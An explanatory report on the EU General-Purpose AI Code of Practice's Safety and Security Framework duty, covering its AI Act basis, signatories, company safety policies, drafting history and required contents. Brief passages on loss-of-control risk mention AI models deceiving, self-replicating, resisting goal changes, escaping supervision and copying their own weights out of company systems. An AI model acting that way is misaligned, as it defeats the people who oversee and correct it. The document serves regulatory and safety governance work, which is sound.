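# The Safety and Security Framework duty in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

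## The AI Act rules behind the Framework duty

A Safety and Security Framework is a document that sets out how the developer of a highly capable AI model will find, measure and limit the risk of the model causing large-scale harm. Companies that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to writing a Framework, acting on it, keeping it current and giving the EU's regulator an unredacted copy. Several AI developers had voluntarily adopted similar safety policies before the Code. The Code linked such policies to a statute, the AI Act, though more loosely than the word "duty" suggests.

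The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it is the first comprehensive law on AI in the world. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as scoring exams or screening people at borders, but Chapter V covers the general-purpose models that many AI products run on. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce that chapter, and it does so through its AI Office.

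### Which models and companies fall under the rules

Alongside the text of the law, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

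The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that gives its model away for free is still a provider under the full definition in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also does this when it offers a product built on its own model, such as a chatbot, even if it does not release the model separately. The exception for purely internal use requires, among other conditions, that the model carry no systemic risk, so the most capable models cannot qualify. The Future of Life Institute notes that a recital, one of the explanatory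 passages at the head of the Act, ties the start of the provider's obligations to the model's placement on the market.

The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The European Commission describes it more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. On that reading, a model could in principle drop out of the category as newer ones overtake it.

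High-impact capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act adds a proxy. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A developer can estimate the total from its hardware and training time before testing the model's capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model by its own decision, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

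A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission. Article 52(1), in the European Commission's *Article 52*, allows at most two weeks from when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. A company that plans a training run above 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission well before the model is finished. One of the Code's deadlines for the Framework runs from this notification.

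Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider does not substantiate it sufficiently. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model as having systemic risk once it learns of the model. The Commission must also ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is public and up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

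It is doubtful that the 10^25 threshold still picks out the right models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in a statement, published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk rules. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Their proposed remedies included a new threshold, a fast way for providers to contest the presumption, and criteria other than computing power. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original number.

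### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
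- It must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- It must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Code, not Article 55, requires a company to write one policy for all its models, fix levels of risk in advance, and send the policy to the AI Office within a set number of days. Article 55 does not use the word "framework". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cites Articles 55(1) and 56(5), along with three recitals, as the legal basis for the Framework commitment. Article 55(1) is the substantive basis, since a company can hardly keep assessing and mitigating risks across many models without settled procedures. Article 56(5) concerns reporting under codes of practice.

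The Framework is therefore one way to carry out the statutory duty. A company without one does not break Article 55 for that reason alone, but it would have to show in some other way how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk.

### The legal status of the Code

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains the Framework commitment, concerns only models with systemic risk. Below, "the Code" usually means that chapter.

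Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, which means the law takes it to have met the duties that the standard covers. Signatories to the Code have no such presumption, and according to the Code's own list of objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

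A company that signs the voluntary Code knows in advance what the Commission will check it against. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that on 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert noted at the time that the AI Board, in which the member states sit, was to assess the Code separately, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists both bodies as having confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Commission will therefore focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines on the Act. Those guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the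 EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55(1) as a signatory, but Article 55(2) requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The article does not list acceptable means, so the provider has to justify its own method without knowing beforehand whether the Commission will accept it. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) described the loss of legal certainty as the consequence of not signing.

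The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a formal legal measure that might have given the Code, and the Framework with it, a firmer legal standing. According to recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its view of the code's adequacy. Article 55(2), which the amendment did not change, still refers to an "approved code of practice", but recital 41 indicates that a finding of adequacy is enough for providers to rely on a code.

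### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the first group of signatories had about 26 members. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code, and by September 2026 it listed 21. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. Eight names disappeared from the list between the two dates, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, but none was a leading model developer.

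A company on the list does not necessarily owe the AI Office a Framework. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the safety chapter is optional for providers that neither develop a model with systemic risk nor intend to. Most of the 21 companies on the list probably have no such model.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. It has the same Framework commitment as OpenAI or Google, while for transparency and copyright it must demonstrate compliance by alternative adequate means. Meta refused to sign at all. It objected, as Euronews reported, that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken the wrong course on AI. It was still absent from the list in September 2026. The AI Act binds Meta regardless. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

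### When the rules apply

Under *Article 113, EU AI Act*, the duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which provides for fines on providers of general-purpose models, did not apply until the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's other enforcement powers began the same day. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists among them the powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. For a year, providers therefore had binding duties that the Commission could not enforce. During that year, the Commission expected them to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

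*Article 111, EU AI Act* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafting chairs named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. The extra time makes little difference to the Framework duty, because a Framework applies at company level and covers all of the company's models. A signatory that has since released a newer model with systemic risk already needs one.

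The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates above for general-purpose models. It left Articles 51, 52 and 55 as they were, along with the paragraphs of Articles 111 and 113 that set those dates.

### The ten safety commitments

The safety chapter turns the four duties of Article 55(1) into ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises. Commitment 1 is the Framework. Signatories also commit to identify systemic risks (2), analyse them (3), decide whether they are acceptable (4), and implement safety mitigations (5) and security mitigations (6). They send the AI Office a Model Report on each model (7), allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company (8), report serious incidents (9), and keep records and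 publish summaries where necessary (10). In the Framework, a company describes its procedures for carrying out the other commitments, including its rules for accepting a risk under Commitment 4 and its division of responsibility under Commitment 8.

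## Company frameworks and the drafting of the Code, 2023 to July 2025

AI companies were publishing documents much like the Framework almost two years before the Code appeared. Anthropic (2023) released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea for such policies came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The drafters of the Code adopted the basic design of these company frameworks and spent eight months settling how much of it to require.

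### The if-then design

Most company frameworks rest on a promise that if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, the company will not go ahead without particular protections. Nobody can predict which model will first have a given capability, but a company can decide how to respond before it has a finished product waiting for release.

A company starts with a threat model, which is a plausible route from an AI model's capability to a catastrophe. According to METR, the most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the point at which an AI model would make that route dangerously easy. It then tests its models for the capability, typically during training, before release and after release. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, because a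 model that fails a test due to poor prompting looks safer than it is.

Reaching the threshold triggers two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the version the company offers, for example by filtering dangerous questions and answers. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or, in more serious cases, stops developing the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

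Most thresholds are described in words such as "significantly help" or "meaningful", so whether a model has reached one depends largely on who judges the test results. METR names xAI and the start-up Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement, but a benchmark may be a poor measure of real danger.

### The three company frameworks in force in July 2025

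When the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, Anthropic was using version 2.2 of its policy, in effect since 14 May. OpenAI was using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates to 15 April. Google DeepMind was using version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February. The three are easiest to compare on help with weapons of mass destruction, because each had a threshold for it.

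Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model needs the ASL-3 protections if it crosses the CBRN-3 threshold, meaning that it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic published plans for these protections in October 2024, which it described as non-binding. They included classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, and a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights.

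Under version 2.2, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. The two also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. If a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so creates a serious risk for the world, the policy says Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the reasoning that its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

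Anthropic changed its policy twice in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security measures have to stop. A footnote that had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

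OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first area, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, each new model might look like a small step beyond existing AI tools. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it needs appropriate security controls while it develops the model. A model is Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

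OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, approves the threat models and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. Leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same group and leadership, and OpenAI undertook to review it at least once a year. OpenAI's clause about rivals has more conditions than Anthropic's. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

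Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Under version 2.0, a model reached the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it could help an actor with few resources enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The company recommended securing such a model at about the second of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. It would not make the model generally available until an internal governance body had accepted a safety case, a written argument that the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Councils within Google and Google DeepMind made these decisions. Version 2.0 also had the loosest clause about rivals of the three frameworks, under which adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. The company expected to revise the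 text as it learned more, and it replaced this version in September 2025.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without protection, one company's restraint does little for public safety and may put the company at a serious disadvantage. But every company can reason this way about the others, and each relaxation then gives the rest a reason to follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival partly answers this objection, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept the promise. A rule that covers all the competitors would remove much of the need for these clauses.

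### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

A company framework works only if the company follows it, and in these years there was little public evidence on that. Anthropic's account of its first year is therefore worth a close look. When it issued version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic published a list of instances in which it had not met the full letter of the earlier version:

- It finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out.
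- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy with others that it considered better. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should also have updated the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

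Anthropic concluded that all of these had posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, and it gave the teams time to do better work. Weak elicitation could be more serious because it can hide the capability that an evaluation is meant to detect. Anthropic judged this risk to be low and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

The remedies show more about self-enforcement than the lapses do. In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, clarified the ambiguous passage, and amended the policy to note that current techniques could not give confident predictions about the safety margin. Each change has a sensible explanation, and a first attempt at such a policy was bound to contain rules that did not work. But Anthropic also wrote the rules, found the breaches, assessed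 how much they mattered and chose the remedies, without needing any outside body to agree. The public knows about the breaches only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint public promise to publish policies of this kind. The commitments called for thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies have joined since, according to METR. The commitments had no legal force and no regulator enforced them, but they made the if-then design a shared expectation for the industry. They also gave the drafters of the Code an international text to build on, which was useful because Article 56 of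 the AI Act requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account.

### The first two drafts, November and December 2024

Work on the Code began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. More than two thirds of the participants were academics or individual experts and only 4 per cent were model providers, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The providers also had separate workshops with the AI Office, where CSIS expected the most relevant discussions to take place.

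The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Like the final Code, it required a Safety and Security Framework with the company's risk management policies and a separate report with the results of risk assessment and mitigation. It encouraged companies to publish both documents. The Framework was then Measure 7. The draft also required tiers of severity, with at least one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", close to the wording of the Seoul commitments, but it left open how to define the tiers. CSIS pointed out that this was hard because the most advanced AI has no accepted and measurable limits for intolerable risk, unlike aviation and energy.

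Participants had two weeks to comment. CSIS predicted that civil society would press for stricter measures and for publication, while providers would object to the burden and to exposing trade secrets. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, did not fit this division. In its comments on the draft, summarised in *EU AI Act*, it asked for requirements that organisations of different sizes and open-source developers could meet.

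Some respondents had found the Framework's scope and structure unclear, so the second draft, published on 19 December 2024, gathered the scattered requirements into one commitment with six measures. It was also much more demanding. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a signatory to set risk tiers for every systemic risk it identified, including at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. Where possible, the tiers were to follow a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies. The signatory had to estimate when it would reach each further tier and name the milestones it expected along the way. It had to describe the conditions under which its mitigations might fail and say where no adequate mitigation existed yet. It also had to state in the Framework when it would not proceed with a model.

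The second draft attached performance indicators to many of these duties, such as a target that 100 per cent of identified risks should have an unacceptable tier. A signatory would have to assess every six months whether its Framework was adequate, and check six months after releasing a model whether it had followed the Framework. It would also have to publish the Framework, with redactions where necessary, and give the AI Office an unredacted version within five business days of confirming an update.

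One measure mentioned Seoul and required a company to disclose whether governments or other outsiders had a say in its decisions to develop or release a model. In response to feedback, the drafters added that the measure required only this disclosure, not outside involvement itself. Providers had a related worry about other parts of the text. They feared that outside testing before release, or sending the report on a model to the AI Office in advance, would become a system of prior approval. The drafters answered that the report was due only when the model reached the market. They also recorded that other, unnamed stakeholders still insisted on mandatory external testing before deployment.

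### The third draft, March 2025

The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The third draft, dated 11 March 2025, had sixteen commitments on safety and security and no performance indicators. In several places the drafters explained that the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet an indicator without serving its purpose.

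The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the drafters' reasons for the other changes in notes after each commitment. The draft made risk tiers mandatory only for a list of selected risks, because respondents had argued that tiers did not suit every kind of risk. It dropped the common scale because the scale contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways, but this meant that the AI Office could not directly compare one company's tiers with another's. Companies now had to forecast dangerous capabilities rather than the harm that might follow, because respondents considered outcomes such as widespread economic damage harder to predict.

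Providers particularly disliked the regular assessments, which they expected to create a lot of paperwork for little gain in safety. They objected most to the check on adherence, and wanted reviews to follow material changes rather than a fixed schedule. The drafters removed the adherence check from the Framework review, leaving a narrower one for updated Model Reports, and lengthened the interval between Framework reviews from six months to twelve. Companies still had to assess whether there was strong reason to believe that they would follow their Frameworks over the next twelve months, up from nine in the second draft. Because this assessment concerned future adherence, it would not have revealed Anthropic's four lapses.

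The third draft also limited signatories' duty to publish their Frameworks and reports to cases where publication was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In the first round of feedback, providers had objected that publishing the separate reports on models was too burdensome and went beyond the requirements of the Act. The second draft had responded by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information. The drafters said the change in the third draft aligned the Code more closely with the Act, while noting that publication was already common practice in the industry.

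Other parts of the third draft were stricter. A company had to justify each tier in detail and show how that tier related to a harmful outcome. It also had to assess whether its Framework was adequate for a new model within four weeks of notifying the Commission of that model. The assessment had to include forecasts, planned mitigations and the risks that might arise during development.

The drafters included two partial examples of risk tiers but stressed that they did not endorse the content. In one, a model reaches the unacceptable tier if it can completely automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before reaching that tier, the company needs security at RAND's fourth level, which, according to the example, does not yet exist. A company that adopted this tier would have to stop short of it until somebody developed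 that security, so the if-then design could in principle halt development.

The third draft of the Code was close enough to companies' existing practice that one document could combine them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the third draft and fills in the rest from company policies. METR did not have it checked for legal compliance and did not present it as its ideal framework.

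### From the third draft to the final text

The AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. The Code appeared ten weeks late, with its safety commitments reduced from sixteen to ten. The table compares the Framework provisions in the third draft, from March, with those in the final text by Samwald and colleagues. It includes provisions that were under other commitments in the March draft.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
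|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Document the measures and procedures for complying with all sixteen commitments | Give a high-level description of processes and measures, both current and planned |
| Risk tiers | At least one tier at which the risk is unacceptable, for each selected risk | At least one tier that the model has not reached; all tiers must refer to capabilities |
| Mitigations | Describe them in as much detail as the science allows, with their foreseeable limits and any gaps | Give a high-level description of what the company would need at each tier |
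| Stopping | State the conditions for not proceeding and the steps for withdrawing a model | Not on the list of contents; Commitment 4 governs the decision |
| Forecasts | Cover every capability-based tier that the company's marketed models have not reached | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| Tests during development | Set milestones before training, for example at every two- to fourfold increase in compute | Describe and justify the trigger points in the Framework; no suggested intervals |
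| Responsibility for risk | Covered by the general duty to document procedures | A separate item in the Framework |
| First deadline | Four weeks after notifying the Commission | Four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before release |
| Review | Assess adequacy for each new model, and the whole Framework at least every 12 months | One assessment at least every 12 months, covering adequacy and past adherence |
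| Sent to the AI Office | Framework and adequacy assessments | Framework and updates |

Some provisions hardly changed. A company still has to keep a changelog, explain how it updates the Framework and disclose whether outsiders influence its decisions. The deadline of five business days for sending the AI Office an unredacted copy dates from the second draft, and the final text clarifies that it applies to the first version as well as to updates.

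The change to the risk tiers is probably the most important. The third draft required a company to define in advance a level of risk it would not accept, at least without safeguards. The final text requires acceptance criteria and a justification for them, but the tiers need only include one that the model has not yet reached. A company can therefore comply without labelling any capability as unacceptable. However, once a model has passed the highest tier in the Framework, the company must now define another above it. The third draft did not clearly require this, so a company whose model had passed the unacceptable tier with safeguards in place could have had no higher tier to measure it against.

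The final Framework is also less informative about mitigations. A company no longer has to tell the AI Office in it under what conditions it expects its safeguards to fail, or for which tiers it has none. Similarly, the company does not have to state in advance what would make it stop, although Commitment 4 still makes going ahead depend on whether the risk is acceptable. Most of the company frameworks that METR examined do contain stopping conditions, so on this point the Code requires less than many companies had already written voluntarily.

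In other respects the text became stricter between March and July. Commitment 1 now requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, and the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The third draft had relied on industry consensus or guidance from the AI Office. It had also included a possible recital reassuring companies that a Framework need not be the most detailed, thorough or conservative available, but the final recitals omit this. The second deadline is also new. Under the third draft, a company that notified the Commission late in a model's development could have released the model before its Framework was due.

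The drafters also restored the adherence check, which they had removed four months earlier. Every Framework assessment must now cover any instances in which the company did not follow its Framework, with the reasons, and the company must plan remedies if there is a risk of further lapses. Anthropic voluntarily did roughly this in October 2024. However, the company still carries out the assessment itself, and Commitment 1 does not require it to send the result to the AI Office. The third draft would have required companies to send the office their adequacy assessments.

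It is hard to say who won these arguments, because the final text has no notes explaining the changes and the chairs spoke only of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the statement published by the Future of Life Institute. The shorter descriptions, the single yearly review and the smaller number of documents for the AI Office match what providers had asked for, but the adherence check, the part of the assessments they had objected to most, returned. In their notes, the drafters often identify providers as the source of an objection but usually include civil society among "stakeholders", which makes its influence on the Framework hard to trace.

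The requirement to publish Frameworks became weaker with each version after December 2024. The second draft required every signatory to publish its Framework, and the third required this only where necessary. Under the final Code, a summary is enough even then. The AI Office receives the full Framework, but the Code gives the public no general right to see it.

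## What the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1 of the Code, in the final text by Samwald and colleagues, lists what a Framework must contain. The list starts with a general description of how the company manages systemic risk, followed by specific items that mostly concern how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Model Report shows how the company applied the Framework to one model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares this report to model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results.

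A company's Framework must take into account the models it is developing and using, as well as those on the market. A model that staff use only for internal research can therefore affect what the Framework has to cover.

### A general description of risk management

The Framework must describe, at a high level, the processes and measures the company uses to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It must also cover measures planned but not yet introduced, so the AI Office can see whether the company's preparations are keeping pace with its models.

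It is less clear how much of the Code the description has to cover. METR interprets the requirement as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which run from identifying risks to securing the model. On that reading, a Framework need not mention how the company writes its Model Reports or handles serious incidents. But the Code's glossary also counts "governance mitigations" as systemic risk mitigations, and places them in Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. This suggests that the Framework should include at least a short account of incident reporting, Model Reports and record-keeping. METR's sample framework includes these subjects anyway, so a company that follows it would probably satisfy either reading.

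### Trigger points

The company must describe and justify its trigger points, the moments when it will run a lighter evaluation of a model. It may define them by time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model or what tools it can use. A model's abilities grow during training and can grow again when engineers connect it to new tools. If the company tested only before release, it might not discover a dangerous capability until its own staff had used the model for months.

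METR's sample sets a trigger at each doubling of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It adds others after each phase of post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, and before a new team or tool gets access to the model. METR leaves blank the harder part, the justification, in which the company has to explain why a model is unlikely to become dangerous between triggers. Test results from earlier models at similar intervals would be one kind of evidence.

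### The four specified systemic risks

Before a company can set acceptance criteria, it needs to know which risks they are for. The Code specifies four that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to develop or by increasing the damage they can do.
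- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model's autonomous work on improving AI.
- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
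- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers. The Code is particularly concerned with extended conversations in which people cannot tell that they are being influenced.

A company must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the areas of harm named in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, such as public health and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. A risk in these areas counts as systemic only if it also meets the rest of the definition. If a company concludes that no other risk does, its Framework needs criteria for only the four specified risks.

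The drafters disagreed about how far systemic risk should extend beyond extreme dangers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and notes that, apart from manipulation, the four specified risks hardly touch on fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* is more positive, because the final text requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they identify risks. The two assessments concern different steps. A company has to consider discrimination, for instance, but it needs acceptance criteria for discrimination only if it decides that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination.

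### Risk tiers and other acceptance criteria

The Framework must describe and justify the acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, these must include risk tiers. Measure 4.1 sets the rules for tiers. For any other systemic risk, the company may choose different criteria if tiers do not suit that risk. For a privacy risk, for example, a limit on how often a model reveals personal data might work better than a scale of capability.

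A company must define its tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, which it can test before anyone is harmed. It may add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). Propensities matter most for loss of control, because a capability test can show how much damage a model could do if it tried to escape supervision, but not how likely it is to try.

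In the Code's glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A company therefore cannot place a model below a tier just because the public version refuses dangerous requests.

Tiers must also be measurable, but the Code does not define the term. A test score is measurable in the ordinary sense, but it can depend heavily on how the company combines its test results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. When they used worst-case results instead of averages, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A company that sets a tier at a fixed score could therefore place the same model above or below it, depending on the method. For the tier to be measurable in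 practice, the Framework should state the method along with the score.

Comparing companies is even harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers' biological evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats. Two Frameworks could contain almost identical tiers for biological weapons and still lead to different decisions about similar models.

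At least one tier must lie above the level that the model has reached, so that the company considers the next level before the model reaches it. The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this procedure keeps each risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. It must consider the overall risk because several risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. The Code does not prescribe a method for judging overall risk, but METR suggests a few, including a fixed limit on the probability of a particular disaster, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure is only an illustration, and many people would find it far too high.

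When a company applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin because its risk assessment may be wrong. The model may improve after the assessment, testers may have failed to draw out its full abilities, or users may find a way around the safeguards. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code doesn't specify its size. One simple method is to treat a tier as reached when test results are still somewhat short of it. The company details each model's margin in the Model Report.

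### The mitigations needed at each tier

For every tier, the company must describe in general terms the safety and security mitigations it would need once a model reached that tier. This follows the if-then design of the company frameworks. The AI Office can later compare the description with the Model Report, which covers the measures the company actually took.

Safety mitigations must withstand people who try to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and offering it to vetted users first. For security, the company must plan at a minimum for insiders and for a capable criminal group, which the Code describes as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems.

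The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it. A company with such a model can leave security mitigations out of the lower tiers but should still plan them for the tiers at which its models would be more capable than the open-weight ones.

Some mitigations have to be in place before a model reaches a tier, although the Code refers to those needed "once" it does. Thieves can steal a model during training, before the company has finished testing it. METR's sample therefore divides the mitigations for its cyber tiers by stage: security before development begins, then restrictions on internal use, then checks on customers before release.

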